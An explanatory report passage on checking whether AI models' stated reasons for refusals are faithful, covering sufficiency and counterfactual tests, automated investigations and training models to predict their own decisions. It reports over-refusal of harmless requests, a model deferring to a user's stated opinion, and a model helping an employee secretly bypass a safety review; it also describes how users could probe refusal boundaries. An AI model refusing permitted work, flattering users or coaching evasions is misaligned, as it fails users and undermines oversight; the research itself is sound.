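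Plainly stating which sentence the model relied on was far more informative than giving the model's own reason, but rewriting that evidence to read better removed most of its value. Step-by-step reasoning helped observers most, but one model's reasoning also helped them predict the other two models, so a large part of its value came from what it revealed about the passage rather than the model. Users of ChatGPT and Claude usually can't read such reasoning in full.

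Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, combined the two approaches by testing the reason a model gave. Small open models read a quiz question with a short profile of each candidate answer. They chose one answer and named a fact they said was missing from the profile of one they had rejected, such as the date of a film director's death. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile contained the fact.

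Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi inserted a sentence that supplied it and asked the model again. As a control, Rastogi inserted an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In 25 of about 380 cases from three models, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate, and in 7 only the irrelevant sentence did. The stated reasons therefore had some connection with the decisions. With three other models the counts were 10 and 6, which are too close to show whether there was a connection.

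The stated reason may be sufficient even when supplying the missing fact doesn't change the decision. The candidate may have had a second defect that was also enough for rejection, as when a refused phone request also contained a threat. The test can refute "I would have chosen this film if its profile had given the date", but refuting "I reject every film whose profile gives no date" would require finding such a film that the model accepts. None of these studies tested whether a reason was sufficient in the strict sense, by holding the stated facts fixed and varying everything else.

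Rastogi also found that adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile changed the model's choice more often than adding the same sentence to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. A close decision can change for reasons unrelated to an edit's content. If an assistant refuses a request but helps after the user adds a sentence about permission, almost any added sentence might have had the same effect.

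### Reasons given in refusals

Refusals to help people get round rules can show whether a moral reason has any influence on a model's decision. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for such help and sent them to 18 versions of recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. Some of the rules were fair and properly applied, while the rest were unjust, absurd, imposed without authority or open to a justified exception.

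The models declined to help with about 96% of the requests to evade fair rules and 75% of the others. Unlike the cyber-defenders' statements of authorisation, facts in the user's favour made these models more likely to help, but they changed the outcome only about one time in five. GPT-5.4 helped with about 10% of the requests about bad rules whether or not it reasoned first. Grok 4 helped with 58% of them, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules.

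In more than half of the refusals that concerned bad rules, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the responses identified such discussion more often than human reviewers did. A tenant who reads a sympathetic paragraph about an unfair housing rule might conclude that the decision depends on fairness and return with stronger evidence that the rule is unfair, but most of these models would usually still refuse.

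This doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false. A model may refuse because the proposed method is dangerous, no matter how bad the rule is. But Pattison and colleagues found that the models still declined 59.6% of requests that needed no dangerous knowledge. A stricter test would change only the fairness of the rule in each request.

Research on models' internal activity suggests one way a stated reason could fail to match what caused a refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds in open models. Both kinds shared a dominant pattern of internal activity, and the paper describes refusal as a shared commitment that the model then specifies by type. If chat assistants work similarly, something in the wording of a request could trigger the general commitment to refuse, and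 the model could then supply a reason of the appropriate type. The user would learn what kind of refusal it was but not what triggered it.

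## How to check and train each kind of explanation

Anyone who can run an assistant many times can test its explanations without seeing how it works inside. Testing a sufficient reason takes many varied requests, while testing a counterfactual explanation takes many runs of the same two requests. A developer can also reward a model for explanations that pass these tests, although a badly designed reward would teach it to give useless or false ones.

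### Testing a sufficient reason

Suppose an assistant says, "I refuse whenever someone asks for working steps for another person's phone without verified permission." An auditor could test this in five steps:

1. List the stated facts: working steps, another person's phone, no verified permission.
2. Write many variants of the request that keep all three facts and vary everything else, such as the make of the phone and the user's story, tone and language.
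3. Check that each variant still has the stated facts. A rewrite that replaces "my sister's phone" with "my old phone" no longer tests the reason.
4. Send each variant in a new conversation, through the same product that users have, including its filters. Count the refusals.
5. Repeat the test with one stated fact changed at a time. If the assistant answers some of those requests, the reason needs that fact.

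*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines a rule's precision as the share of variants that get the same decision. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen level, which the paper sets at 95%. For example, a model labelled the review "This movie is not bad" as positive. The words "not" and "bad" were an anchor because nearly every similar sentence containing both got the same label.

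If the assistant refuses all 100 variants, the true refusal rate is above about 97%, with 95% confidence. At a true rate of $p$, the chance of 100 refusals in a row is $p^{100}$, which equals 5% when

$$p = 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.970.$$

It takes 299 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the refusal rate is above 99%. If the assistant answers five of the 100 variants, the lower bound on the rate falls to about 90%. No number of refusals proves that a reason is strictly sufficient. If one wording in 10,000 is an exception, a test with 100 variants has about a 99% chance of finding no exceptions.

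These figures apply only to variants drawn the same way as the ones tested. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with random words of the same grammatical type, favouring those with similar meanings. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the official software for anchors draws its variants differently from the original paper, so two people could report different precisions for the same rule. How variants are drawn can also change which rule passes. For the misclassified review "read book forget movie", the anchors method gave a two-word reason with a precision of 94%, while Watson and colleagues, who replaced words with "plate", needed three words.

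An auditor could test an explanation of a refusal on paraphrases written by a model, messages from real users, or messages from people trying to get around the rule. The refusal rate may differ between these sources. Real messages are best for predicting what honest users will experience. To find out whether a thief could get through, the auditor should search for exceptions deliberately instead of sampling at random.

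Ribeiro and colleagues also give a method for finding a reason. It starts with no conditions, keeps adding whichever fact raises the precision most, and stops once there is enough confidence that the precision is high enough. Reasons found this way still need a fresh test, because when Watson and colleagues ran the method on 100 credit cases with a target precision of 90%, its rules missed that target in 14% of them.

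The anchors Ribeiro and colleagues found show what a good sufficient reason can reveal. In a model that predicted which released prisoners would be arrested again, one anchor for "re-arrested" included being male and being black. In a lending model, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan, but for middling scores the anchor also had to include the loan amount. Ribeiro and colleagues expect longer anchors for cases near the decision boundary, so people who narrowly miss a loan may get the most complicated reasons.

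### Testing a counterfactual explanation

Now suppose the assistant says, "If you had verified permission, I would have given you the steps." The auditor could test this as follows:

1. Make the stated change and nothing else. Here that means setting up a test account with a real record of the owner's permission, because typing "the owner agreed" would test a different claim.
2. Send the original request and the altered one many times each, always in new conversations.
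3. Compare the two refusal rates.
4. Make an irrelevant change of similar length, to see whether almost any edit would have had the same effect.
5. Try smaller changes. If one of them works equally well, the explanation is true but not minimal.

A fall from 27 refusals in 30 runs to 3 in 30 is clear evidence, but a small fall could be due to chance, because a rate near 50% measured on 30 runs has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

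Testing an explanation in a new conversation matters, but keeping the old conversation can help the model write it. Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a counterfactual across 20 model-task combinations. In 12 combinations, the model's edits reversed its decisions most often when the original prediction was still in the conversation.

Trying smaller changes is the hardest part because the auditor has to decide what counts as small. Getting permission verified, for example, may add one line to a record but take the user a week. Random testing can support the claim that no smaller change would work but can't prove it, because the claim covers every smaller change. Sufficient reasons have the same weakness. The auditor can at least publish the list of smaller changes that failed.

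### Searching for the words that matter

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, automate the search for a counterfactual when the same prompt can produce different outputs. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model. Most of the stories were negative in tone, but some were positive, so a single positive story after removing "horrible" would not show that the word made the difference. They therefore compared the average tone over many stories. Without "horrible", the average became positive, although many stories were still negative.

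Goethals and colleagues did not study refusals, but their definition carries over easily. Let $r(x)$ be the share of runs in which the assistant refuses request $x$, and let $x_{-E}$ be the same request with a set of words $E$ hidden. Then $E$ explains the refusal if

$$r(x) > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad r(x_{-E}) < \theta$$

for some chosen threshold $\theta$, and hiding only part of $E$ would not be enough.

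Goethals and colleagues use an algorithm that replaces each word in turn with underscores, usually running the altered prompt ten times. It keeps every word whose replacement is enough by itself to change the result, then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest. In tests on two small models, the explanations for politically slanted or toxic output averaged just over one word. To explain the tone of a text, the researchers hid whole sentences, and those explanations averaged just over two sentences.

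Ten runs per test is too few for borderline requests. Suppose an assistant refuses a 20-word request 60% of the time whichever word the algorithm hides. With a threshold of one half, each test has about a one-in-six chance of falling below the threshold by luck, with fewer than five refusals in ten runs. The search would therefore produce about three false explanations. Retesting each result with new runs would remove most of them.

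The threshold should also depend on what the refusal is meant to prevent. Goethals and colleagues used the average for tone, but for toxic output they set the threshold very low and ran each prompt 100 times, because even rare toxic replies matter. Similarly, a developer might care whether an assistant refuses recipe questions most of the time, but for questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, they might care whether it *ever* answers.

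Hiding words identifies what triggered a response but not what to write instead. If the assistant refuses "How to kill a python process" but no longer refuses when "kill" is hidden, the assistant's developer learns that it overreacts to that word. The programmer who asked still has to think of replacing "kill" with "stop".

### Automated investigations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that uses AI models to test explanations, because testing them by hand is slow. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a target model to each of tens of thousands of prompts. An investigator model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model then judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.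 A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. It had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic.

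| Version of the program | Approximate share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Both inputs renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Inputs renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the inputs do | 73% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |

These experiments test both forms of explanation. Renaming both inputs is a valid counterfactual but not a minimal one, since renaming either one alone removes most of the errors. The last row shows a small test of sufficiency, in which the investigator kept the names, removed the rest of the program, and got the same mistake.

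CHIVE can study refusals and failures to refuse in the same way. In one investigation, a model had helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the explanation was that the operator had instructed the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves the rate by at most 15. They exclude edits in between, and their main results also exclude behaviour that shifts with trivial rewording. The test items are therefore more clear-cut than real refusals, many of which are borderline.

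They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace some of this rerunning. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether each edit would change Gemma's behaviour, using the conversation alone or with one of three such tools. It scored 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One tool describes the model's activity in ordinary language, but when the edited feature did cause the behaviour, the description stated this only 0.6% of the time. Tools that alter the internal activity might do better, but the researchers excluded them because using them is close to running the experiment itself.

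For now, an auditor who wants to know whether a stated change would reverse a refusal should make the change and rerun the assistant.

### Training a model to predict itself

Untrained models are often wrong about their own decision boundaries, so developers might train them on the results of such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on roughly 40,000 examples each. Each example showed the model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour, with "yes" or "no" as the answer.

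The training worked well on new conversations, including some from a different source, and both models ended up about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. The gains were more uneven in a test where a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the model had to answer whether its verdict depended on that opinion. Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where its verdict did depend on the opinion and 9% of those where it didn't. Even after training, the larger model answered yes in only 11% of the cases where its verdict depended on the opinion.

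Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at identifying when a planted hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. Their explanations of other behaviour helped weak observers predict what the models would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations had become confident, specific and often wrong. Such an explanation of a refusal might leave a user worse off than a vague reason would.

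Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning a model writes before it answers by rewarding reasoning that helped another model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. In one set of experiments, the original question included a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the altered question left it out. In another, a model wrote more varied alterations, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely.

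With planted hints, the score for detecting real influence while avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points. One trained model, asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's stated opinion, and then did so. Training had made the model admit that it deferred to the user, but had not made it defer less. With the more varied alterations, observers' accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and Hase and Potts saw no sign that training on one kind of alteration helped with the other.

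The training also worked poorly for hints against an answer. In a further experiment, the score rose from 34% to 72% for hints that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% for hints that an answer was wrong. That may be a problem for refusals, which often depend on something in the request that counts against helping.

Refusals also present a difficulty because a model can learn to predict what would change its decision only from examples in which the decision changes, and these can be scarce. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model to predict how instructions would affect its refusals, such as an instruction saying that the user works for a children's homework programme. The instructions almost never turned an answer into a refusal, so the model never learned to predict that they would. Developers would have to collect requests close to the boundary between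 answering and refusing, such as pairs of similar questions of which the model refuses only one.

It is also hard to decide which explanation is correct. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the most influential word in a text by testing and uses it to write training explanations, including counterfactual ones. The paper calls these "pseudo-faithful" because truly faithful explanations aren't available. A single-word method would fail when a refusal is overdetermined, meaning that several facts are each enough to cause it, because removing any one of them wouldn't change the decision and each would seem to have no influence.

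### Training on the reasons in refusals

Developers often teach a model to refuse by showing it examples in which a standard sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", comes before a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what each part teaches. They trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests, varying only the wording of the refusals.

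They then tested the models on two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", and two sets of harmful requests. The table shows the share of each set that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

| Refusals used in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sentence, then reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Standard sentence alone | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
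| Reason, then standard sentence | 60% and 54% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason alone | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested action | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Dropping the standard sentence prevented many false refusals, and so did naming the requested action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "This kind of behaviour is illegal". However, the model also answered slightly more harmful requests. For another model, Mistral 7B, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 1% to 6% and from 0% to 8% when the most specific reasons replaced the standard sentence and reason. A developer might accept such an increase for questions about petty theft but not for questions about pathogens.

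The fixed wording seems to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. They suggest that a repeated opening encourages a model to react to surface features such as risky words. They also tried adding the standard sentence only to refusals of requests that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%.

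A model trained on reasons alone can fail to tell users that it is refusing. When asked how to blow up a house, one such model replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, but did not state that it would not help. This conflicts with Anthropic's rule that Claude must be open about declining. Giving the reason first and the refusal last avoids the conflict and keeps part of the benefit.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to draft a response, criticise it against a list of principles supplied by the operator, and then revise it. The table compares the trained models' refusals with refusals from the same models before training, when they were given either the principles alone or the principles with instructions to criticise and revise.

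| | Principles only | Principles and instructions to revise | Trained to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals | 3,224 | 3,175 | 3,179 |
| Refusals without explanation or alternative | 18.1% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| Explanation based on a principle | 80.6% | 84.1% | 91.4% |
| Alternative based on a principle | 66.4% | 72.5% | 91.1% |

The largest improvement was in alternatives, which refused users tend to value. But the trained models' final responses were about twice as long as those of the untrained models told to revise. The explanations may also be unfaithful to what drove the decision, which Bell and colleagues acknowledge their results cannot rule out.

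Neither study tested the reasons by altering the stated facts. Kim and Kim's results support using specific reasons to make better decisions, and Bell and colleagues' results support training models to give fuller refusals. A developer who also wants faithful reasons would need a test such as the ones for sufficient reasons and counterfactuals.

### What different rewards would encourage

Rewarding a model for every valid counterfactual does not train it to find small changes. Suppose a lending model refuses everyone below some income and must give the income that would have been enough for an applicant who earns 28,000. If the model can't predict its own cutoff reliably, its safest answer is a million. Rewarding only small changes has the opposite effect, because the model would score best by answering 28,001, which is almost certainly false.

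Combining the two is harder than it looks. Let $c$ be the stated income in thousands, and suppose that the model considers every cutoff between 30 and 40 equally likely. For any $c$ in that range, the chance that the statement is valid is $(c-30)/10$. If the reward is 1 for a valid statement minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each thousand of extra income, the expected reward is

$$R(c) = \frac{c-30}{10} - \lambda(c-28).$$

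The model does best by stating 40,000 when $\lambda$ is below 1/12 and by suggesting almost no increase when $\lambda$ is above 1/12. No value of $\lambda$ makes an answer in between best, so a slight adjustment of the penalty can replace needlessly large changes with false ones.

It is better to give credit for a small change only if the change works:

$$R(c) = \frac{c-30}{10}\,\big(1-\lambda(c-28)\big).$$

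With $\lambda = 0.05$, the unsure model scores highest by stating 39,000, which is valid 90% of the time. A model that knew its cutoff would score highest by stating it exactly, so this reward also encourages a model to learn its cutoff. But doubling $\lambda$ lowers the unsure model's best statement to 34,000, which is false 60% of the time. A developer therefore needs to check validity separately from the combined reward.

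Rewarding sufficiency alone would encourage overlong reasons. A model could repeat the user's whole message and add "I refuse all requests exactly like this", which would pass nearly every test without explaining the refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by considering only rules that are precise enough and looking for the one with the widest coverage, meaning the share of cases it applies to. If all 16 cases in the locked-phone example are equally likely, the three-fact reason covers two of them. Adding "and you made no threat" keeps the precision at 100% but halves the coverage.

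Rewarding coverage or brevity also encourages vague reasons. "I refuse harmful requests" is short and seems to apply widely, and a model could explain away any exception by labeling the answered request harmless. To prevent this, independent judges should decide which requests are harmful before seeing which ones the model refuses. If they can't agree, the reason is too vague to test.

Both kinds of explanation can be trained by rewarding those that help an observer predict the model's behaviour, but this may encourage longer text. When Hase and Potts relied only on rewards, the average length of the model's reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words. When they instead had the model rewrite its misleading reasoning and trained it on the corrected versions, the average was 133 words and training took less time.

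### Whether the decisions change too

A model can make its explanations more accurate by describing its decisions better or by changing its decisions to fit the explanations. In two of Hase and Potts's four main tests with varied alterations, observers predicted the model's answers more accurately because the answers had become easier to predict, and the model's reasoning added nothing extra. An assistant could similarly make "I refuse anything about locked phones" perfectly accurate by adopting that cruder rule and starting to refuse people locked out of their own phones.

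*Self-CTRL* (2026) compares training a model's explanations to match its refusals with training its behaviour to follow its explanations. The first raised a measure of how well the two matched from 0.36 to 0.92. The second raised it only to 0.62, partly because the explanations stayed vague. Training both raised it to 0.91. In a separate check, the model refused 3% of requests both before and after explanation training, but 7% after mixed training.

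A model's refusal rate can stay the same while its decisions change. For example, it could refuse 30 requests out of 1,000 before training and a completely different 30 afterwards. Developers should therefore run the same requests before and after training and count how many decisions changed in each direction. Bell and colleagues report nearly the same totals before and after training, but these don't show whether individual decisions changed. The effect can be large. When Kim and Kim changed only the wording of the refusals, the model became much more willing to answer harmless requests.

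Karvonen and colleagues tried to keep the smaller model's decisions fixed while training it to predict its own behaviour. They penalised it for changing the probabilities it gave to words in ordinary conversations. Its ordinary behaviour hardly changed, and the penalty did not improve its predictions. They suggest that a developer could therefore train explanations last, after settling how the model should behave.

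Sometimes a developer should change the assistant's decisions rather than its explanations. If an assistant says "I would help if you were authorised" but refuses authorised defenders more often, its explanation describes a better policy than the one it follows. Training it only to report its real behaviour would make the explanation accurate but leave the bad policy in place. The developer has to decide whether the explanation or the policy is wrong before choosing what to train.

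### Self-knowledge and leakage

A model that predicts its own decision boundary more accurately can also reveal more about it. In a chat, the smallest change that gets a refused request answered may well be a false claim, such as "I'm a nurse". Rewarding an assistant for suggesting small, valid changes to the text would therefore teach it to suggest lies that work. To avoid this, the developer could give no reward for conditions that users can meet just by saying they do.

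Yes/no predictions can leak just as much. A user could ask, "Would you answer if I left out the word 'exploit'?" and then ask the same about a hundred other edits without sending any of the requests. A developer that watches for repeated refused requests might not notice this. Assistants should probably treat a question about whether they would answer a dangerous request much like the request itself.

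Better self-knowledge may still help attackers less than it seems to. Karvonen and colleagues found that a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. An attacker who can run enough experiments could build such a predictor without asking the assistant about itself. Building one takes thousands of runs, though, so accurate answers from the assistant would still save a lot of work.

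The developer can use the model's accurate predictions internally without giving users everything the model has learned about itself. For example, it can find harmless requests that the assistant refuses because of a single word, and correct those refusals before anyone needs an explanation. The developer can decide separately what the assistant should tell users and train it to do that, as Man and colleagues did with their system for explaining blocked actions.
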